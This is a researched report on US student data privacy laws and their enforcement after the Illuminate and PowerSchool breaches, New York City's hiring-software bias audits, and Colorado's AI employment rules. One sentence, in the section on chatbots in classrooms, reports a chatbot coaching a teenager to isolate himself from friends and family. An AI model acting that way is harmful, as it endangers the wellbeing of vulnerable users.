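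The act contains no penalty of its own. The attorney general enforces it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. A private person can sue under that law only after losing money or property, and a pupil whose data a company has sold has usually lost neither. The April 2025 version of AB 1159, a California bill, included a right for pupils to sue if a violation of the act had actually harmed them.

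SOPIPA also lets an operator use pupils' information to develop and improve its own product, and a company could describe training an AI model in those terms. A California law signed in September 2026 bars technology companies from using student data to train or develop AI models, according to *Tech companies are selling kids' data* (Echelman, 2026).

### Purchasing rules in New York and Illinois

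New York passed *Education Law 2-d* in the same 2014 budget that shut inBloom out of the state. The state's detailed regulations, known as Part 121, followed in January 2020. The law covers schools and their "third-party contractors", which include companies, non-profit organisations and individuals that receive student data under a written agreement. *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that some other student privacy laws bind only schools directly.

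A New York school's contract with a company that receives student data must include the company's plan for protecting the data. It must state what the company will use the data for, what will happen to the data when the contract ends, and how the company will hold its subcontractors to the same duties. The company must encrypt the data and limit which employees can see it, and it may not sell the data or use it for marketing. If someone breaks into its systems, the company must tell the school within seven days of discovering it. The school must publish a parents' bill of rights on its website, with information about each contract. The state's chief privacy officer can bar a company that violates the law from accessing student data for up to five years.

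Illinois's *Student Online Personal Protection Act* (SOPPA, 2017) began with bans much like California's. An amendment in force since July 2021 added purchasing rules. Schools must sign a written agreement with each operator that lists the data the operator will receive, requires it to delete the data when the school no longer needs them, and settles who pays for a breach. Schools must also post the agreements and a list of the operators online. An operator must tell the school about a breach within 30 days of determining that it occurred, and the school then has 30 days to tell parents.

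Parents, and often the district itself, may not know which companies hold pupils' data. The published lists provide this information, which a use ban does not. They also create a lot of work. A district that uses 300 products and spends five hours on each contract needs 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one employee.

Districts in many states have reduced this work with a shared model contract, the National Data Privacy Agreement, which the Student Data Privacy Consortium maintains. It has standard clauses and a supplement for each state's law. A company that signs with one district can also sign a general offer, which lets any other district in the state sign on to the same terms. A small district can thus get terms that a large one negotiated. The shared contract makes it easier to get promises from a company, but each district still has to check whether the company keeps them.

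### Enforcement after a long delay

New York reached its first major settlement with a contractor under Education Law 2-d in February 2024, almost ten years after the law passed. The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT college entrance test, paid $750,000 over allegations that it had shared and sold students' personal information, according to Goodwin's *College Board Settles for $750,000 Penalty for Sharing and Selling Student Data* (2024). Students had supplied much of that information while taking tests at school.

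California first enforced SOPIPA on 6 November 2025, when it joined Connecticut and New York in a settlement with Illuminate Education. Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement* (2025) describes the case as also the first under Connecticut's student privacy law and New York's second major action under Education Law 2-d.

Illuminate sells software that schools use to track attendance, grades, behaviour and mental health. In January 2020 and February 2021, a security firm it had hired warned that Illuminate's handling of accounts on an internal server created a high risk, partly because many inactive accounts remained open. In December 2021, hackers entered Illuminate's cloud storage with an access key belonging to an employee who had left years earlier. Over eleven days they copied hundreds of unencrypted backup files. A monitoring tool flagged 44 suspicious events,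 but nobody at the company reviewed them. Illuminate noticed the intruders only on the day they began deleting its files.

The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* records the state's settlement with Illuminate. The company's contracts with New York districts required it to encrypt their data, close the accounts of departing employees, keep access keys out of its program code, and return or destroy the data when a contract ended. The state found that Illuminate had broken all of these terms, including by keeping the data of at least three districts whose contracts had ended. Illuminate neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also undercounted the victims at first, reporting about 1.1 million New York students in 2022 and finding the rest only in 2023, under a new owner.

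The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) gives the sums and the numbers of students used to calculate the last column.

| State | Student data law | Students affected | Payment | Per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SOPIPA (now KOPIPA) | 3 million | $3.25 million | $1.08 |
| New York | Education Law 2-d | 1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.00 |
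| Connecticut | Student Data Privacy Law | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |

California's attorney general also said the breach had compromised the sensitive data of more than 434,000 students, and the state received about $7.50 for each of those students. Either figure is far below the penalties that California's laws allow. If a court had counted one violation for each of 3 million students, penalties of $2,500 per violation would have totaled $7.5 billion.

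The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc.* relies on only one part of SOPIPA, the requirement of reasonable security. It does not accuse Illuminate of advertising to pupils, profiling them or selling their data. The state also invoked its general data security, medical privacy and false advertising laws, so it could probably have brought much the same case without SOPIPA. The use ban therefore remains untested almost eleven years after it took effect.

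One likely reason for the lack of cases is that companies must report breaches, while a secret sale of data leaves no public trace. An attorney general with a small staff will tend to take cases that arrive documented. Companies may also be obeying the bans, but nobody appears to have audited enough of them to find out. Google stopped scanning pupils' email for advertising in April 2014, five months before California enacted SOPIPA, so at least one large company changed its practice under public pressure and private litigation alone.

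New York's contracts helped the state after the breach, because officials could compare each specific promise with what the company had done. But no one had checked whether Illuminate kept those promises, so the contracts did not prevent the breach. The settlement partly corrects this by requiring an outside security audit within a year and three more in later years. The FTC brought its own case over the personal data of 10.1 million students nationwide. Its order, finalised in June 2026, requires Illuminate to delete data it does not need and to run a security programme, but imposes no fine.

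### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool sells the systems in which many American districts keep enrolment, medical and disciplinary records. In December 2024 a hacker used a subcontractor's account to copy data from them. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson is Investigating PowerSchool Over Data Breach* (2025) put the number of people affected at more than 62.4 million nationally and nearly 4 million in North Carolina. The plaintiffs in the federal litigation put the national figure at about 50 million.

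Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025 over a breach that, according to the Texas Attorney General, exposed data on more than 880,000 of the state's schoolchildren and teachers, including Social Security numbers, disability records and children's bus stops. The company had advertised "the highest security standards" but, according to the state, lacked even multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Texas sued under its general laws on deceptive trade practices and identity theft. It has also had a student data law modelled on California's since 2017, but the announcement of the suit does not mention it. Texas probably chose the general laws for practical reasons, since they carry well-established penalties and do not require the state to show that PowerSchool is an "operator" under the student data law.

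Families and school districts have sued too, and the US District Court for the Southern District of California is hearing their cases together. In March 2026 the judge let much of the litigation continue, including claims against Bain Capital, the investment firm that bought a majority of PowerSchool in October 2024. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital’s Motion* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' theory that Bain had PowerSchool move security work to cheaper contractors abroad, creating the weakness the hackers exploited. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

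The districts' breach of contract claims also survived, according to KTMC's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by a law firm on the plaintiffs' side. An advantage of purchasing rules is that a district can sue when a company breaks a signed promise, with little need for an attorney general, whereas SOPIPA doesn't give schools their own right to sue.

A few suppliers hold so much data that a single breach can affect many of the country's pupils. In May 2026 a breach of Canvas, which many schools and universities use to set and collect assignments, affected 275 million students, parents and staff, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Reminds North Carolinians to Protect Their Information* (2026). A single district can do little to inspect a company of that size.

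### State vetting and school AI policies

As introduced, Vermont's bill H.650, *An act relating to educational technology products* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), would have required every provider to register each year and every product to pass a state review before a school could use it. The version that the House passed in spring 2026 kept the registration requirement but replaced the state review with a study. Providers would have to list their products, name those they knew schools were using, and attest that each complied with state and federal privacy law.

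The House also removed fines of $50 a day, up to $10,000, for uncertified providers that kept operating (EdSurge, *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process*, 2026). In early May the bill was before the Senate. If enacted, it would take effect on 1 July 2026, and the state's education agency would report by November 2027 on who should do the certifying.

An attestation is much weaker than a certificate because the company vouches for itself. Illuminate signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary public commitment to protect pupils' data, in 2016 and stayed on the list of signatories until August 2022, seven months after it discovered the breach. A register would at least give officials a list of products to check and grounds to prosecute companies for false statements.

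Utah chose to study school software first, through a law signed on 18 March 2026 that requires the state board of education to examine how public schools use it, review best practices and issue guidance. Utah also passed limits on classroom screen time for every grade. In February, its legislature sent the governor a separate bill on vendors' compliance with privacy law. Rhode Island legislators considered a vetting bill in 2026.

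Other states have regulated schools' own decisions about AI. Ohio's 2025 budget law told the state education department to publish a model AI policy by the end of that year and required every district to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026. Tennessee imposed a similar duty on its school boards in 2024. A 2025 Illinois law required the state board of education to issue guidance by July 2026. These laws put no duty on software companies. A district's policy works as a purchasing rule if it decides which chatbots teachers may assign, but a district can also adopt a policy that deals only with cheating.

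California's package of 13 child-protection laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, lets families opt out of school laptops, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Like any consent rule in a school, the opt-out helps only if the teacher has another way to assign the work.

### A general chatbot in the classroom

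Suppose a high school buys 500 accounts on the same general chatbot that its developer sells to offices, and pupils use it to plan essays. In California the developer is almost certainly not an operator under SOPIPA. Hundreds of millions of people may use the chatbot, so its primary use is not K-12 schooling, and the developer did not design or market it for schools. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide adds that general-audience products stay outside the act even when pupils can reach them through a school product. SOPIPA would therefore not stop the developer from building profiles of the 500 pupils and targeting advertising at them.

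Another California statute, also from 2014, sets terms for contracts under which a school's software supplier handles pupil records. School Data Leadership's *California Student Data Privacy Laws* distinguishes these contract rules from the duties that bind companies directly. The contract rules require districts to include a clause limiting the supplier to the uses of the records named in the contract. For a general chatbot, this protection depends on whether the district treats it as educational software.

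New York's law treats any developer that receives student data under a written agreement with a school as a third-party contractor, whatever its product was designed for. Under Part 121, a written agreement can be an online one that a user accepts with a click. The developer may not sell the data or use them for marketing, and must report a breach. The statute covers personal information from a school's student records, which includes a class list that the school uploads but may not include what a pupil types about a parent's illness. The school could argue that the developer keeps the conversations on the school's behalf, which would make them school records.

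Illinois has purchasing rules, but its student data law, SOPPA, defines an operator almost as California's law does. SOPPA therefore does not require a school to sign the prescribed agreement with the chatbot's developer. Whether a student data law covers the developer depends more on how the law defines the companies it regulates than on whether it uses a ban or a contract.

If the developer sells a separate edition for schools, California's bans probably apply to that edition because it is designed and marketed for K-12 use, even if the underlying model is the same. The bans would also stop the developer from using what pupils type into the school edition to target advertising at them in its ordinary chatbot.

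A model developer can also come under the rules indirectly. If a tutoring company builds an app for schools on someone else's model, the tutoring company is the operator. SOPIPA lets it share pupils' data with a service provider only under a contract that forbids the provider from using the data for anything but the contracted service. New York likewise requires contractors to bind their subcontractors to data protection duties. The model developer owes its duties to the tutoring company, and the school may never learn who the developer is.

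The gap is widest when the developer has no agreement with the school, such as when a teacher suggests a free chatbot and pupils open personal accounts at home. Neither SOPIPA nor Education Law 2-d then covers the developer, and COPPA protects only pupils under 13. California's 2026 ban on training AI with student data will help older pupils only if it applies to companies that SOPIPA does not cover.

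In a pending proposed class action, four public school pupils in Spokane, Washington, accuse Microsoft of collecting and profiting from student data through its partnerships with schools, according to Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*. Microsoft sells much of the same software to offices, so the case could test how far a law written for school suppliers applies to large general vendors.

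All these laws govern what a company does with pupils' data, but few cover what a chatbot tells a pupil. A chatbot that teaches a child incorrect chemistry, writes the child's essay or encourages self-harm may comply with every clause of the New York and Illinois contracts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), one of the cases behind California's September package involved a teenager whom a chatbot had coached to isolate himself from his friends and family. A district could write limits on a chatbot's answers into its purchase contract, but neither New York's nor Illinois's student data law requires it to.

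## Mandatory bias audits in New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates certain software that employers use to sort job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an outside auditor test it each year for bias by sex and race, and must publish a summary of the results. When enforcement began in July 2023, no other government in the world required bias audits of commercial software.

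### Which tools the law covers

Council Member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and it became law at the end of 2021. The council left the detailed rules and their enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a city agency that licenses businesses and polices wages and sales practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Penalty Schedule* (2022) describes the department's schedule of fines as the first guidance under the law, issued while employers still had many unanswered questions about its meaning. The department proposed its main rules in September 2022 and revised them after each of two public hearings, according to CIO Dive. It also put off the start date twice.

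The statute covers software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. In ordinary English, that phrase would include a score that a recruiter reads alongside an interview report. The department's rule is much narrower, covering a score, ranking or similar output only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

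Suppose a bank gives applicants up to 40 points for the software's score, 30 for an interview and 30 for a work sample. The bank needs an audit because the software's score counts for more than either of the other criteria. If the bank changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30, it no longer needs one, although the software is the same and may cause many of the same people to be rejected.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the public comments on the draft rules and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They trace both the narrow definition and the omission of disability, pregnancy and age to industry lobbying. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the definition, and Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

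### What an employer must do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors need no licence. The auditor normally works from records of how the tool treated real applicants and may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a meaningful result, the auditor may use test data instead.

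The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer may refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires it to agree. Most candidates can therefore be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

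All these duties fall on the deployer. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software firms based elsewhere. But the deployer usually rents the tool and cannot inspect how it works. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, note that a vendor may cite trade secrets and refuse to take part in an audit, leaving the employer legally responsible for a test it cannot run.

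Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The statute does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so employers cannot easily calculate their exposure. Unlike Illinois's biometric privacy act, the law gives applicants no private right of action. They can only complain to DCWP, which accepts reports of a missing audit, summary or notice, according to its page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Complaints that a tool discriminates go to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

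### How an auditor calculates bias

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for the same job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. Their selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the men's impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

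Under the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring practice harms the less selected group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.80, so the result does not break the rule.

Local Law 144 borrows the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose software gives women a ratio of 0.30 can publish that figure, send out the notices and keep using the software without violating the law, though it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

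The published ratio can also be wrong because applicants often decline to state their sex or race. Suppose the software also rejected 50 people who left the question about sex blank. The auditor must report the number of such applicants but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio is still 0.80, though the real ratio depends on the sex of those 50 people.

| The 50 unrecorded applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
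|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 50 of 100 = 0.50 | 40 of 100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Half men, half women | 50 of 125 = 0.40 | 40 of 125 = 0.32 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 = 0.50 | 40 of 150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All men | 50 of 150 = 0.33 | 40 of 100 = 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the last case, women are selected at the highest rate, and men have a ratio of 0.83. The same published figure could therefore reflect a serious disadvantage for women or a slight one for men.

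Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, but few employers interview half of the people who apply. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above the median. The audit would show a ratio of 1 for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.04 ÷ 0.16 = 0.25.

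Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or some part of that process.

### Null compliance

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything.

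Nobody knows how many employers had to post an audit report, although Sharma and Molamohammadi cite this result as showing that only 5% of employers posted the required reports. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for outsiders' inability to tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

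The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops and warehouses. The search also took place only a few months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been arranging their first audit.

Of the 18 reports that employers posted, 13 were distinct, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the students began searching.

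Employers have good reason to hide bad results, though this does not prove that they do. A low ratio on a company's website is evidence for a discrimination suit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. New York State may have increased that risk by writing disparate-impact claims into its Human Rights Law, a change covered in Paul Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026). Such claims challenge practices that put a group at a disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend that effect.

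### The 116 audits

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, tried to collect every audit published under the law. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no register and employers post audits wherever they like on their sites. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the team began saving copies. By early November 2024, it had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits.

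The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report the team cites. The gap does not measure how many companies broke the law, because much of that software may fall outside it. The law's narrow definition, which employers apply themselves, probably explains a good part of the gap.

In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. A full audit reports 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), so audits with at least one low ratio can be common even if low ratios are rare. This helps reconcile the 53% figure with the Cornell study, in which nine of 386 ratios were low. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, rather than men with women overall.

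Demographic data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. They concede that this is unlikely, and the share falls to 28% if those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The 70% figure is best read as a measure of the uncertainty that the missing data create.

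The data behind some audits had little to do with the employer. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores will find very little bias whatever the real software does. Employers can also post audits of pooled data that includes few or none of their own applicants. Several large companies that used the same vendor's tool appeared to have posted results from the same underlying analysis. One auditor gave "passed" marks even when audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

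Some of these faults broke the rules. The team could not find the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it, and it found a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But most of the weaknesses, including the missing data, the pooling and the median, are legal. Two of the six authors work for the ACLU, which has criticised these audits since 2023, and the team may have missed some reports. The team did publish its data and code, so others can check the counts.

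### The Comptroller's audit

In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council why it had done so little. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, the previous mayor's administration had given it no new money for the law, and it had not received many complaints. She described its approach as "education-first".

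The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these bias audits.

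The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department's reviewers had not used its investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office, although both were available to them.

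No court or agency has confirmed the Comptroller's 17 suspected violations, and one company may account for several of them. Still, the comparison reflects very badly on the department, because it already had the evidence in its files. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so all of them had published something. The review left out employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations would probably be.

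The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software ranked the application and almost never knows how much weight the employer gave the score. Biased hiring software also produces no event comparable to the breaches that forced companies to report themselves in the student data cases.

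### What changed in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to commit to fully investigating the possible violations the Comptroller had already identified, though it may look into some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises, because a better complaints system still depends on people who rarely know they have something to complain about.

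The department's leadership changed within weeks of the Comptroller's report. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, chose Samuel Levine, the former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run it. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani Appoints Pro Labor Lawyer to Run Worker Protection Agency* (2025), Mamdani said at the announcement that many of the city's laws were going unenforced, largely for lack of money, and promised to double the department's funding.

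The department's funding has since increased. Documented's *Mamdani's Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency* (2026) reports that only 40 people handled thousands of complaints and hundreds of investigations in 2024. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), Levine told the council in May that the department had 409 staff, authority to employ 561, and a budget of about $78.5 million for the coming year. The mayor's plan adds 181 posts by 2029. But Levine said the first 77 would go to putting major new laws into effect, and Local Law 144 is an older law.

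The department has directed its increased enforcement mostly at other areas. Levine's testimony listed actions over delivery workers' pay, hotel fees, employment agencies, debt collection and a used car dealer, but none under the hiring law. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes similar priorities. A new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Staff with these data skills could presumably also check published bias audits.

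By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) included algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early concerns and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department does not appear to have announced any penalties under Local Law 144 by early December 2026, almost three and a half years after enforcement began.

The council's own addition is Local Law 25 of 2026, which it passed in December 2025 and which took effect without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and daily work of the city's own employees. The law does not change the duties of private employers, and it expires once the department delivers its report.

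### Was the audit or the law at fault?

Critics of audits can argue that better enforcement would not have helped much, because the law relies on applicants to read the results and act on them. Cornell's students had training and half an hour for each employer, yet they mostly failed to find the documents, which were too technical to guide a decision. Even a clear audit would not show applicants whether the employer's human reviewers are fairer, since nobody audits the reviewers. Under stricter enforcement, employers would have the same reason to avoid a bad result, and they could lawfully do so by giving the software slightly less weight. They could also look for a lenient auditor, since they choose their own.

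The last objection applies to audits in general, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Wright and colleagues cite, suggests a remedy. Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories cut their pollution. However, New York's hiring law sets no such limit for employers to meet.

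Defenders of audits can reply that New York never properly tried them. Most of the employers that answered the Cornell survey had placed themselves outside the law's scope, auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the department missed problems in documents it had already collected. These failures are enough to explain why so few audits exist, so the low number is not evidence of what a well-enforced audit rule would do.

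The evidence supports the defenders' explanation for why there are so few audits, but the critics are right to doubt the value of the existing ones. Most of the faults Gerchick and colleagues found were allowed under the rules, so perfect enforcement would mainly have produced more reports of the same kind. Publishing a ratio, with no required response to a bad one, has failed to push employers towards fairer software. New York has not tested audits that go directly to a regulator who must act on them.

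Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to file an audit with the agency before using a tool and giving auditors much greater access to the software. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, which would remove most of the employer's power to exempt itself. They also suggest a minimum ratio, though they admit any figure would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would give the audit consequences, but it would also increase the temptation to choose data that meet it, so it would probably work only if the employer no longer chose the auditor.

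The law has changed some hiring practices even without penalties. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York City. If other employers do the same, biased software will reject fewer New Yorkers, but human reviewers will screen their applications instead, and employers don't have to publish those reviewers' selection rates.

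## Duties of care, notices and appeals for AI in employment decisions

An audit under New York City's hiring law compares groups of applicants, but it doesn't tell rejected applicants why they were rejected or give them a way to contest the decision. Colorado, Illinois, California and Connecticut have written other rules for employers' use of AI, most of which rely on one or more of three mechanisms. A *duty of care* requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination. *Liability for discriminatory results* holds a company responsible for a hiring practice that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, however careful the company was. *Procedural rights* entitle a person to a notice, an explanation, the correction of errors or human review, whatever the result.

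Suppose a hospital's screening software rejects nurses over 40 twice as often as younger ones. Under a duty of care, the hospital breaks the law if it never tested the software, or tested it and ignored the results. Under results liability, a rejected nurse can win even if the hospital tested carefully, unless the hospital can show that the needs of the job justify what the software measures. Under procedural rights, the hospital complies if it sends each nurse the required notice and reviews her case on request, even if older nurses are still rejected more often.

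### Colorado's 2024 act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to place broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a *consequential decision*, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care or similar goods. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability.

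The developer had to give deployers documents describing the system's training data, limits and intended uses, and how it had tested the system for bias. If the developer learned that the system had caused discrimination or probably would, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

Deployers had most of the duties. They had to run a risk management programme, notify people before using the system to help make decisions about them, and explain any adverse decision. They also had to write an *impact assessment* at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the risks of discrimination, the steps taken to reduce those risks, and plans for monitoring. The attorney general could demand a copy, but rejected applicants could not.

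A company that met these requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this presumption. The act also gave a defence to a company that broke the rules but found and fixed the fault itself, through feedback it had invited, adversarial testing or internal review. To use this defence, the company also had to follow a recognised risk framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

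For example, an employer's own review might have found that its software marked down applicants with gaps in their work history, most of whom were women. An employer that then removed that factor and followed the NIST framework had a defence, but one that first learned of the fault from a newspaper probably did not. The defence therefore gave companies a reason to review their own software. But the NIST framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing risks, and it sets no limit on the difference in outcomes between groups. A company could follow it and still use software that gave women an impact ratio of 0.5.

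Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He objected in his signing letter that the act regulated results regardless of intent, although civil rights law had done the same for decades. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer because a replacement was coming. No employer had to write an impact assessment under the act, so nobody knows whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination.

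### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Polis signed the replacement with broad bipartisan support on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
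| Duty of care | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Defence for following a risk framework | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Yes, including tests for bias | Kept, without the tests for bias |
| Notice before use | Yes | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
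| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days, with data sources on request |
| Correction of data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
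| Record-keeping | Impact assessments and related records | Records that demonstrate compliance, for three years |
| Sharing of liability for discrimination | Not covered | Added |

Colorado's rewritten act defines a covered tool more broadly than New York City does. A bank that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview can avoid a New York audit, but Colorado's act covers the same software if its score affects who gets the job. The act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. It also excludes a general chatbot that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided its usage policy forbids that use. If a recruiter uses such a chatbot to rank résumés, the act probably applies to the employer. The chatbot's developer must provide documents only if it marketed or licensed the product for such decisions.

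The act defines human review as review by someone who has the authority to change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. But the employer has to offer a review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. If software rejects 9,700 of 10,000 applicants and a tenth of them ask for a 20-minute review, the employer needs about 323 hours of staff time. Some employers will argue that this is not commercially reasonable, and the large employers that reject the most people will be able to cite the most hours.

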